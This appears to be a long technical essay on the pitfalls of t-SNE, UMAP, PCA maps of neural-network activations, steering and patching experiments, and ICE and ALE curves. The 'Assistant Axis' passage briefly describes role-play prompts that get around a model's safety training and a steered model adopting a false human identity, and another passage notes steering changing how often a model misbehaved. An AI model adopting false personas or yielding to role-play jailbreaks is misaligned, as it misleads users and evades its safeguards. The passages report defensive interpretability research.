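Suppose house A has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4. With σ = 1, its affinities for them are 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes them 101 and 104. Both exponentials shrink by a factor of *e*⁵⁰, but one is still 4.5 times the other, so the affinities are still 0.82 and 0.18. The distances themselves change from 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20, so the second neighbour goes from being twice as far away as the first to being 1.5% farther.

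Real points can have such distances if there are enough features. Suppose each house gets its own new feature, which is √50 for that house and 0 for every other house. Any two houses then differ by √50 in two of the new features, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

Bergam and colleagues use this to build *impostor* data sets. They shrink all the squared distances by the same factor, which also doesn't affect t-SNE, and then add 1 to each. If the largest squared distance after shrinking is 0.01, every pair of points in the impostor is nearly the same distance apart. They prove that for any data set and any fraction, some impostor has that fraction of the original's silhouette score and the same possible t-SNE maps as the original at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score close to 0. In the house example, if all distances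 are 1 within groups and 2 between them, the silhouette score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances lowers it to 0.015.

They also made an impostor from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the real one.

An impostor keeps the original order of the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours and the groups are still there, though very faint. The theorem shows that a reader can't judge the strength of a cluster from the width of the gap around it on the map.

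Bergam and colleagues prove that every map t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can come from points that are almost equidistant. Starting with 200 equidistant points, they changed the squared distances by no more than 1% and obtained very different maps. They chose these changes deliberately, and random errors would rarely produce such tidy maps. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so small errors may matter more there than an analyst would expect.

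Running PCA before t-SNE, as many people do, breaks the exact cancellation, but in tests on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, data sets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar maps. UMAP behaved much the same, drawing the impostor blood cells with clear clusters but in different positions. This may be because UMAP subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour from its other distances. Adding a constant to the plain distances therefore leaves UMAP's weights unchanged, while adding a constant to the squared distances changes them somewhat.

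### Is the constant just noise?

Defenders see the same property as an advantage. Lause and colleagues found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores on t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the full gene data. They think this shows that distances in thousands of dimensions are already poor guides, so a map may be better if it doesn't preserve them, though a critic could say the maps exaggerate how separate the cell types are.

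Noise acts much like an added constant. If each of 10,000 features contains independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.005, the noise adds about 100 to each squared distance, give or take 1.4, by the same calculation as for random points. House A's true squared distances of 1 and 4 would become about 101 and 104, so a method designed to reproduce distances would draw both neighbours almost equally far away. t-SNE cancels the added 100 and recovers most of the original difference, but it can't remove the variation of 1.4 from pair to pair, which will sometimes make the wrong house look closer.

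Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring a constant may filter out noise, and one of their experiments supports this. They sampled two groups of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the number of dimensions increased, but the t-SNE maps still showed the two groups.

So the same invariance that makes a faint grouping look strong can also recover a strong grouping from noisy data. Because the two situations can produce identical maps, an analyst needs information from outside the map to tell whether the part common to all the distances is measurement error or a real difference between the data points.

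### Hidden clusters and hidden outliers

Maps can also miss real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA map hardly changed.

With independent standard normal features in 2,000 dimensions, the squared distance is about 4,000 between two points but only about 2,000 from a point to the mean. A point added at the mean therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point and reduces their affinity to their own groups. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shapes of its clusters.

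Real text data were also vulnerable, though to many added points rather than a single one. Bergam and colleagues used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, with each article represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. Adding 220 points designed to lie between the clusters roughly halved the topics' silhouette score on the t-SNE map.

They placed these points on purpose, but similar ones could arise by accident. Some software fills in missing values with the column's average, so a row with nearly everything missing would end up almost exactly at the mean.

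Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE limits how extreme an outlier can look. They measure extremeness by the width of the gap between the outlier and the other points, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). On a finished t-SNE map with many points, this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data.

The limit exists because t-SNE averages the two affinities in each pair, which gives every point a total affinity of at least 1/(2*n*) with the others, no matter how far away they are. If the outlier's dot drifts too far out, its affinity on the map falls below that level and the attraction pulls it back.

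The theorem doesn't by itself imply that t-SNE hides outliers, since a dot more than three diameters from all the others would be obvious. But in the experiments, the ratio was seldom above 0.2, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other points. The 50 frauds that t-SNE mixed in with 5,000 ordinary cases, and that PCA mostly kept apart, were all outliers by this definition. UMAP also hid outliers, and tended to put them deep inside clusters whereas t-SNE left them at the edges, so neither method is suitable for finding fraud.

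### How many dimensions neighbourhoods need

A better algorithm might avoid some of these failures, but some limits apply to any algorithm. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, treat the data as a graph that links each pair of neighbours. A map *α-preserves* the graph if, for some distance *r*, all linked points are less than *r* apart and all unlinked points are at least *αr* apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover every link by measuring distances on the map. A smaller α allows some unlinked points to be closer together than some linked ones.

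This requirement is weak in one way, because it doesn't specify how far apart unlinked points should be, but it can still be impossible to meet. Suppose one house is a neighbour of 20 others, none of which are neighbours of each other. With α = 1, all 20 dots must lie less than *r* from the central dot and at least *r* from one another. A plane has room for only five such dots. The point that Bergam and colleagues added at the mean creates much the same pattern.

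Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all graphs with *n* points, the number of dimensions needed is at least:

$$
\frac{\ln n - 2\ln 2}{2\ln(8/\alpha)}
$$

The bound applies to any space with a notion of distance, so it needs a definition of dimension that works for all of them. The *doubling dimension* is the smallest whole number *d* such that 2^*d* balls of half the radius can cover any ball. In a plane, four discs of half the radius can't cover a disc but eight can, so the plane's doubling dimension is 3.

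The bound grows slowly, with log *n*. With α = 1, it exceeds 3 only when *n* is above 4 × 8⁶, or about 1.05 million points. For 10,000 points it is 1.9, which doesn't rule out a plane. Raising the bound by 1 requires 64 times as many points.

Maps on paper or screens use ordinary Euclidean distance, though, and for that the result is much stronger. With α = 1, almost all graphs on *n* points need at least *n*/15 − 1/4 dimensions. Almost all graphs with 34 or more points therefore don't fit in a plane, and almost all with 10,000 points need at least 667 dimensions.

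The phrase "almost all graphs" limits how far either bound applies to real data. In a typical graph in this sense, a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked, so every point has about half the others as neighbours. A neighbour graph of houses is very different, because each house might have 15 neighbours, many of which are neighbours of each other.

Snoeck and colleagues also studied sparse graphs in which every point has the same number of links, *k*. The requirement of *n*/15 dimensions doesn't apply to these, because a number of Euclidean dimensions proportional to *k*² log *n* is always enough. The lower bound still grows almost as fast as log *n*, but with 16 links per point it exceeds 3 dimensions only at about 19 million points. These graphs are also random and lack the overlapping neighbourhoods of real data.

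The definition is also all or nothing, so a map that got 99% of the links right would fail it. Snoeck and colleagues leave open how many neighbourhoods a plane could keep if it didn't have to keep them all, which most users would want to know. For now, the measured recall of 15–40% is a better guide to single-cell maps than the theorem is.

Their results for clustered graphs help explain the measurements. Even when clusters are pronounced, the number of dimensions needed to preserve every link usually still grows with log *n*. They note that this doesn't contradict the proofs that t-SNE can display clusters, because a map can keep a cluster's members together without preserving which of them are neighbours. Lause and colleagues found this pattern in practice, with high accuracy for cell types but low recall for individual neighbours.

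### Checking a particular map

The general results don't settle individual cases. Suppose a t-SNE map of 10,000 house sales shows 300 houses set apart from the rest, and an analyst wants to know whether they form a distinct group.

A quick first test is to simulate 10,000 sales from a single normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real sales, and map them with the same settings. If the simulated sales also break into islands, the real island is weak evidence of a distinct group. The analyst should repeat this several times and try different perplexities. Chari and Pachter found that changing the number of neighbours from 5 to 50 could make a population of cells seem to exist in one experimental condition but not another.

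If the island passes, the analyst can compute its silhouette score from the original features. A high score shows that the island is a cluster. A low score is ambiguous, since it could mean either a faint group or a clear one buried in noise. New measurements can help resolve this. For example, the analyst can map only half the features, mark the houses on the island, and check whether they also stand apart in the other half. An island made of independent noise won't. The analyst should look for a gap rather than just a difference in averages, because even in one continuous cloud the large houses will have more rooms on average than the small ones. Testing the island on the same features that produced it proves little, because the grouping itself creates differences.

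An analyst with questions about individual neighbours can compute recall for each dot and colour the map by it to see which regions to distrust. De Bodt and colleagues warn that such scores are useful for comparing maps but hard to interpret alone, because nobody knows the best score a flat map of the data could achieve. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes an automated way to flag doubtful placements in single-cell maps and choose settings for t-SNE and UMAP.

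Finding structure that the map hides requires other checks. To find points like the one at the mean, the analyst can count how often each row appears among other rows' nearest neighbours, remove any with extreme counts, and redraw the map. To find outliers, it is better to skip the map and rank rows by distance to their tenth nearest neighbour in the original features.

The layout of the clusters is the least reliable part of the map. To improve it, Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, recommended starting from PCA and combining several neighbourhood sizes. Even then, distances between groups should come from the original data, and so should any measure of how well the merged pancreas cells are mixed. Chari and Pachter measured the mixing for each program by counting how many of each cell's neighbours in the full data came from the same experiment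 as the cell.

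## Does a pattern in a map of activations show what the network uses?

An ICE curve is most informative when its feature means something by itself, as house size does. A single pixel carries so little information that its curve is nearly flat, even if an image classifier relies on the object containing it. A language model's inputs are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens have no numerical order, so a curve from "Monday" to "Tuesday" would have no values in between.

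An analyst could vary the activation of one unit in a network and draw a curve, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. According to a common explanation, described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), a layer represents far more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own *direction*. A direction is a list of weights for all the layer's units, much like the loadings of a principal component. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for very many directions that are nearly at right angles, so the concepts interfere with one another only slightly. If this is correct, researchers need to find the directions before they can vary anything meaningful, and maps of activations are one way to look for them.

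### From game screens to directions

An influential early example is a 2015 t-SNE map of a network that had learned to play Space Invaders. It placed game states according to the activations of the network's last hidden layer. Zahavy and colleagues made their Atari maps the following year. In 2019, *Activation atlases* did something similar for image classifiers. An atlas divides the map into a grid, averages the activations in each cell and generates an image that would produce roughly that average, so a viewer can see what each region responds to.

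Some newer maps show directions instead of inputs. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called an *SAE feature*, which is different from an input feature such as a pixel. Engels and colleagues sorted the SAE features of GPT-2, an early language model, into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them. They then used PCA to plot the part of the activations that each cluster accounted for. Three of the plots showed rings, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century.

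The rings usually appeared on the second and third axes, because the first axis measured how strongly the SAE features were active. Someone who looked only at the standard map of the first two axes could have missed them.

### Present but unused

A ring or a cluster shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. The house-price predictor, for example, used only roominess and not the direction in which houses varied most. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) likewise notes that structured information in a language model's activation does not establish that the model uses it for the task.

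GPT-2's activations for the weekdays form a ring, but the model correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", when guessing a day at random would get about 7 right. For months, whose activations also form a ring, it got 10 of 144, when guessing would get about 12. The rings may have some other use in GPT-2, but they don't enable it to do calendar arithmetic.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation for such rings. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. Write *c*(*i* − *j*) for how often months *i* and *j* occur together, counting December and January as neighbours. A table of these numbers has waves as its eigenvectors:

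$$
\sum_{j=1}^{12} c(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12} = \lambda\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{12} c(i-j)\sin\frac{2\pi j}{12} = \lambda\sin\frac{2\pi i}{12}
$$

The cosine and the sine have the same eigenvalue, so a method like PCA ranks them together. Plotting one against the other puts the twelve months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that this kind of symmetry produces such shapes in word-embedding models, which represent each word by the words that appear near it, and they found matching shapes in large language models. The shapes persisted even when they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. A ring can therefore come from the statistics of the training text, whether or not the model uses it.

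### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses a pattern, researchers change the activations along it and check whether the output changes as predicted. Write *h*(*x*) for the activations of one layer, *u* for the rest of the network and *v* for the direction they want to test:

$$
g_i(t) = u\left(h(x_i) + t\,v\right)
$$

This is an ICE curve with a direction in the activations as its horizontal axis. Researchers call the change *steering*. They can also delete the part of the activations that lies along *v* (*ablation*) or replace it with the corresponding part from another input (*patching*).

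In a good test, the researcher predicts what should change and what should stay the same. The test also needs a control, such as changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disrupt a network.

### Days of the week

Engels and colleagues ran such a test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small language models that could answer about 60% of the weekday questions. They reduced the activations for the day's token to five principal components and fitted a linear formula that turned these into a position on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the position to Thursday's and set everything else in the layer to its average, so that only the circle carried information about the day to later layers. They tried six alternatives for each question, 294 changes in all.

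In the early layers, this had almost as much effect as replacing the whole layer. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer scored 2.58 higher than the old one on average. The scores are logarithmic, so this gap corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. The ring found with the SAE worked nearly as well, with a gap of 2.01.

The experiment is good evidence that these models use the circle to identify which day a question is about. It doesn't show how they add two days to it. The map suggests that they might rotate the circle by two sevenths of a turn, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses ordinary base-10 addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

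Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction, from a month question into an addition problem, produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large, and never produced a month. Even when the model had given the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum. The calculation takes place around layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears reliably only at layers 22 to 25. The model does use the circle on the map to identify the day or month, but it doesn't calculate the answer in the way the circle suggests.

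Engels and colleagues also noticed on a map that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the ring represented continuous time. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) seemed to support this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They drew a smooth curve through the days in layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along the curve moved probability steadily from one day to the next, whereas steering in a straight line across the ring made it jump between days.

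Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering at layer 2, so that the rest of the network had to process the change. The output now changed in steps, hardly moving near each day and changing quickly between days. They argue that the late-layer result was smooth because activations there feed almost directly into the output.

They also tested whether positions between days stand for times of day. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour that the model predicted. The table compares a move halfway to a neighbouring day with equally large moves in other directions:

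| Direction of the change | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring | Under 0.02 hours |
| Random | Under 0.03 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Off the ring, towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |

So the model represents the time of day, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the ring. The shifts that Engels and colleagues saw are real but small. Explicit clock times caused shifts of at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either, because they moved the activations towards the centre of the ring instead of around it.

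Gupta and colleagues point out that days are discrete, so a concept such as colour might behave differently. But drawing a smooth curve through seven points does not show that anything lies between them.

### Characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. In one example, the lines are about 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which won't fit, so the model should predict a line break. A shorter word like "tin" would fit. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out the number of characters itself.

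A linear formula could recover the character count almost perfectly from the activations after an early layer. Gurnee and colleagues note that this doesn't mean the model stores the count along a single line. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six axes kept 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve somewhat like a helix.

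They then tested the six-dimensional space in two ways. Deleting the leading components noticeably worsened the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break, and they compared this with deleting random sets of components. In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activations for the true count and added those for another count *c*:

$$
h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c
$$

Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break. The test is convincing because the effect was specific. The researchers also traced part of the mechanism. The model has a second curve for the line's width, and some components rotate one curve to line up with the other when the line is nearly full.

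PCA directions can overlap with directions the network uses for something else, so deleting them could have unintended effects. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters less here because the model tracks the count at nearly every token.

### The Assistant axis

In a third example, *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. Each model gave 1,200 responses per role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and ran PCA on the averages.

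The leading axis ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and reviewer. The roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models, and the models' normal assistant persona lay close to one end. Later axes were harder to interpret and less consistent across models. On the third axis, the roles' positions had a correlation of 0.56 between two of the models, and the other model's axis was unrelated to theirs.

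In their tests, Lu and colleagues steered the models along the difference between the average activations for the normal assistant and for the other roles, a direction similar to the leading PCA axis. Steering away from the assistant made the models more willing to take on a new identity. When a model called Qwen was told to act as a debugger and steered this way, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that use role-play to get around a model's safety training.

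They also developed a gentler intervention that changes the activations only when they fall below a threshold τ on the axis. With *v* scaled to length 1, the rule is:

$$
h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0)
$$

If the threshold is 5, the rule adds 2 along *v* to activations that measure 3 on the axis and leaves activations that measure 6 unchanged. In the two models where the researchers tested it most fully, the rule cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and the threshold using these same evaluations, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

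The axis also leaves a lot out. The demon and angel roles are about equally far from the assistant on it, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. In ordinary conversations, all the axes from the role-playing data together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations.

Researchers have tested maps of emotions in a similar way. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used 211,225 labelled texts to find directions for different emotions, which formed a circle on a plane of pleasantness and arousal. Steering within the plane affected several behaviours. The researchers fitted the plane to those two qualities, so its axes are not in themselves a discovery. In a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the main axes of the emotion directions roughly matched the same two qualities, and steering changed the model's preferences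 and how often it misbehaved.

### Pictures that misled

A smooth curve on a PCA map can come from pure chance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a common kind of plot that shows how a network's weights change during training. They compared it with a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. For a walk of *n* steps in many more than *n* dimensions, they worked out the coordinate on axis *k* at step *t*, and the share of variance that the axis keeps:

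$$
\text{coordinate} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{k}\cos\frac{\pi k t}{n}, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}
$$

The first axis accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. On a map of these two axes, the walk follows a parabola, although its steps have no pattern. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

The same formula gives a baseline for other ordered data. If the 150 averages in the character-counting study had been a random walk, six axes would have kept about 91% of the variance, close to the 95% that Gurnee and colleagues found. The high percentage and the smooth curve are therefore weak evidence by themselves that the model uses the curve, and the stronger evidence comes from the interventions.

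An axis can also measure something trivial. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), the leading axis at one layer accounted for 92.2% of the variance but was almost perfectly correlated with the length of the activation vectors. After the researchers scaled every vector to the same length, the leading axis's share of the variance fell to 26.1%.

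A ring can also have a mundane explanation. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text with a hidden variable that moves between eight states. The average activations for the states formed a circle on a PCA map, but traces of the previous state could have made neighbouring states look alike. When the researchers used only text from before the first change of state, the circle disappeared from the map. The states still kept their ring order in other dimensions, so the pattern was real but much less prominent than it had looked on the map.

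The choice of data can mislead too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to work out what single units of the language model BERT respond to by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. They used four collections of text. For unit 221, three of the collections gave three different answers:

| Collection | Sentences that activated unit 221 most |
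|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages | Events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | People taking things out of pockets and briefcases |

On average, each unit seemed to have 2.5 meanings across the four collections. Random directions looked as meaningful as units. People agreed there was a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions and 80% of those for units, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences.

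A UMAP map helped to explain this. Each collection formed its own cluster, so the top sentences for a given direction came from a different region each time. Sentences in the same region tend to resemble one another, so almost any such list looks coherent. The frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a unit's axis in 23% to 30% of cases within a single collection, but in only 1.9% of cases in all four. Even 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, so a few directions probably do have a general meaning, though a researcher with only one collection couldn't have told which.

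### What a map supports before and after a test

Without an intervention, a map of activations can support a claim about what the activations contain, such as "this layer distinguishes weekdays in these sentences", but not a claim that the network uses the pattern. The claim about content is stronger if the pattern also appears in a different collection of text and differs clearly from a suitable baseline, such as a random walk for ordered data.

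A successful intervention shows that changing the pattern changes a particular behaviour in that model, on that kind of input. The network may have other routes to the same answer. Engels and colleagues set the rest of the layer to its average partly because these backup routes might have interfered.

Even a successful test can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching part of a layer can create an illusion. Suppose a layer has two units. One is +1 for French text and −1 for English, and the output ignores it. The other determines the output but is 0 for all normal text. Patching the French value into an English case along the diagonal *v* = (1, 1)/√2 gives:

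$$
h' = (-1, 0) + v\left(v\cdot(1,0) - v\cdot(-1,0)\right) = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)
$$

The output changes because the patch has switched on a unit that normal text never activates, but it looks as if the network had been using the language of the text. PCA would not choose this diagonal, because the second unit doesn't vary in the data. The risk is greater for methods that search for a direction that has the desired effect on the output.

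Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion also covers good explanations, and that their practical examples result from how they trained and evaluated the method. Feucht and colleagues used a method of the disputed kind, but they also found that directions they had fitted only to addition problems steered the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. An accidental direction would be unlikely to work on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

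How much of this matters depends on the purpose. Someone trying to make a chatbot safer can use the Assistant axis if it reliably reduces harmful answers on new prompts, even if "assistant" only roughly describes what it measures. But explaining how a model adds days to a date requires testing the calculation as well as the circle in its activations.

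## Do ICE curves describe the predictor where there are data?

Large homes usually have many rooms, but an ICE curve changes only one feature, so as floor area increases, the curve for a one-room flat reaches a 300-square-metre home with one room. The predictor returns a price for it, and a plain plot doesn't show that the training data contained no such home. Critics of ICE and partial dependence plots think these predictions make the curves untrustworthy. Some defenders reply that a curve should show what the predictor does, whether or not the case exists.

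### How far a curve leaves the data

Take two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, and a house with *x*₂ = −1. Houses like it have an *x*₁ of about −0.9, give or take 0.44. The ICE curve for *x*₁ covers the whole range of the data, so at some point it sets *x*₁ to 2. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, allowing for the correlation:

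$$
D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{4 + 3.6 + 1}{0.19} \approx 45
$$

If the features were independent, *D*² would be 4 + 1 = 5. The density of the data at a point is proportional to exp(−*D*²/2), which for two normal features is also the share of points at least as far out. About one house in 12 would be at least as far out as this one if the features were independent, compared with about one in 6.7 billion when their correlation is 0.9.

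On a plot that runs from −2 to 2, less than half of this house's curve lies within two standard deviations of the values for similar houses. The partial dependence plot has the same problem, because it averages curves like this one.

### The empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues simulated data to show what such a stretch of curve can look like. They drew 1,000 points with two features between −1 and 1, but never both positive. The outcome was 10*x*₁², plus 1 if *x*₂ was at least 0, plus a little noise. They fitted a random forest and drew the ICE curves for *x*₁.

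The forest had no training data where *x*₁ and *x*₂ were both positive. The curves for points with positive *x*₂ still rose to the right of *x*₁ = 0, roughly in proportion to *x*₁², because the forest carried over the pattern from points with negative *x*₂. This agreed with the formula, but the training data and the curves would have been the same if the true outcome had been flat or falling in the empty quadrant.

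To make such guesses visible, they mark each curve at its observed value. In the simulation, colouring the curves by the sign of *x*₂ makes the gap obvious, since no curve for a positive *x*₂ has its mark on the right. In their diabetes data, the highest curves for skin thickness belonged mainly to younger people, and the marks showed that the effect of very thick skin on these people's predicted risk was an extrapolation.

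The marks show a gap only if the analyst colours them by the right feature. Without the colours, the marks for negative *x*₂ would fill the right-hand side of the plot and hide the gap.

### What predictors do away from the data

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an early version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) compared predictors with a known truth. In their simplest test, the outcome was *x*₁ plus noise, and a second, irrelevant feature had a correlation of 0.9 with *x*₁. They fitted random forests and small neural networks to 200 points and repeated this 100 times. The ICE curves followed the truth reasonably well near the data but could differ greatly from it elsewhere.

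The neural networks' predictions differed more from one another farther from the data, whereas the forests were biased and responded to the irrelevant feature. A tree divides the plane into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must extend to the data along one edge or the other. Some trees therefore use points with a similar *x*₁ and others use points with a similar *x*₂, so the forest's prediction depends on both.

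Hooker and Mentch's larger test used ten features with known coefficients. Two of them, *x*₁ and *x*₂, had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and the same coefficient as three independent features. They scored each feature by shuffling its column and measuring how much the error grew. Each prediction on the shuffled data is a point on some row's ICE curve. With forests and neural networks, *x*₁ and *x*₂ scored higher than the three equally important features, and often higher than a feature with a larger coefficient. With linear regression, all ten features were ranked correctly. The misranking therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible predictor, a common combination.

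A regression with interaction terms can fit the data well and still predict badly away from them. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston housing data. It explained about 92% of the variation in home values, more than their neural network or random forest. Yet shuffling one zoning variable raised its mean squared error by about 220, when the variance of home values was only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the error rose by 0.72. They also computed Shapley values, which mix features from different rows in a similar way. For one tract with a median home value of $8,800, the calculation included a prediction of minus a million dollars.

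The random forest was much less affected. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) offers a likely reason but does not test it directly. A forest's predictions are averages of training outcomes, so they stay within the range of those outcomes, whereas a smooth formula can keep rising or falling indefinitely. This limits the size of a forest's errors, but Hooker and Mentch's results show that the curve can still have the wrong shape.

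Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each curve as a solid line only where the feature's value is plausible given the others. For the house with *x*₂ = −1, the solid part would run from about −1.8 to 0. But they warn against averaging only the solid parts. In the example, the average at *x*₁ = 2 would then include only houses with a high *x*₂, so the averaged curve would show the effect of *x*₂ as if it were an effect of *x*₁.

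### Many weak correlations

With hundreds of features, a curve can leave the data even if no two features are strongly correlated. What matters is how well all the other features together predict the one being changed. Write *R*² for the share of its variance that a linear regression on the others explains. If those others are uncorrelated with one another, the shares simply add up:

$$
R^2 = \sum_{k \ne j} \rho_{jk}^2, \qquad 100 \times 0.09^2 = 0.81 = 0.9^2
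$$

A feature correlated at 0.09 with each of 100 others is therefore as constrained as one correlated at 0.9 with a single feature. In both cases, only 19% of its variance remains once the other features are fixed. A scatter plot of any of the 100 pairs would show no visible pattern, and in a table of 500 rows about half of these correlations would not be statistically significant.

Weak correlations don't always add up like this. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.1, *R*² stays below 0.1 however many features there are, because the other features mostly repeat the same information. An analyst can't tell the two cases apart by looking for large pairwise correlations. The analyst has to predict each feature from all the others and check the predictions on held-back rows. When features outnumber rows, an ordinary regression fits the training rows perfectly and is uninformative,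 so the check requires a more restricted method.

Strong correlations also combine to leave less of a feature's variance unexplained. In the data on 392 cars used in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Grömping, 2020), engine displacement had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of cylinders, which alone would leave about 10% of displacement's variance unexplained. With all the other features in the table, about 4% was left.

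Light spectra are an extreme case. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) considers predictors that infer the make-up of an atmosphere from its brightness at many wavelengths. A very high value at 4.3 micrometres occurs only if the atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide, and then the values at 4.2 and 4.4 are also high. An ICE curve raises only the 4.3 value, which gives a spectrum that no atmosphere could produce.

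### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a curve that stays close to the data. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE) uses only small changes in a feature, and makes each change only to cases that already have about that value. The definition and the estimate are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{ALE}_j(v) &= \int_{v_{\min}}^{v} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j}\,\middle|\,X_j = z\right]dz - \text{constant} \\
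\widehat{\mathrm{ALE}}_j(v) &= \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in N_k} \left[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\right] - \text{constant}
\end{aligned}
$$

To compute it, we cut the feature's range into intervals. For each of the *n*ₖ rows in interval *k*, we run *f* with the feature set to the interval's upper end *z*ₖ and again with it set to the lower end *z*ₖ₋₁, keeping the other features as they are, and subtract the second output from the first. We average the differences within each interval and add the averages from left to right. The constant shifts the curve so that its mean is zero.

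Suppose a predictor prices a house at 500 times its size in square metres times its number of rooms, and the table has six houses. This is the calculation for size, before the final shift:

| Interval | Rooms in its two houses | Changes in prediction | Average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 m² | 2 and 3 | 25,000 and 37,500 | 31,250 | 31,250 |
| 75–100 m² | 3 and 4 | 37,500 and 50,000 | 43,750 | 75,000 |
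| 100–125 m² | 4 and 5 | 50,000 and 62,500 | 56,250 | 131,250 |

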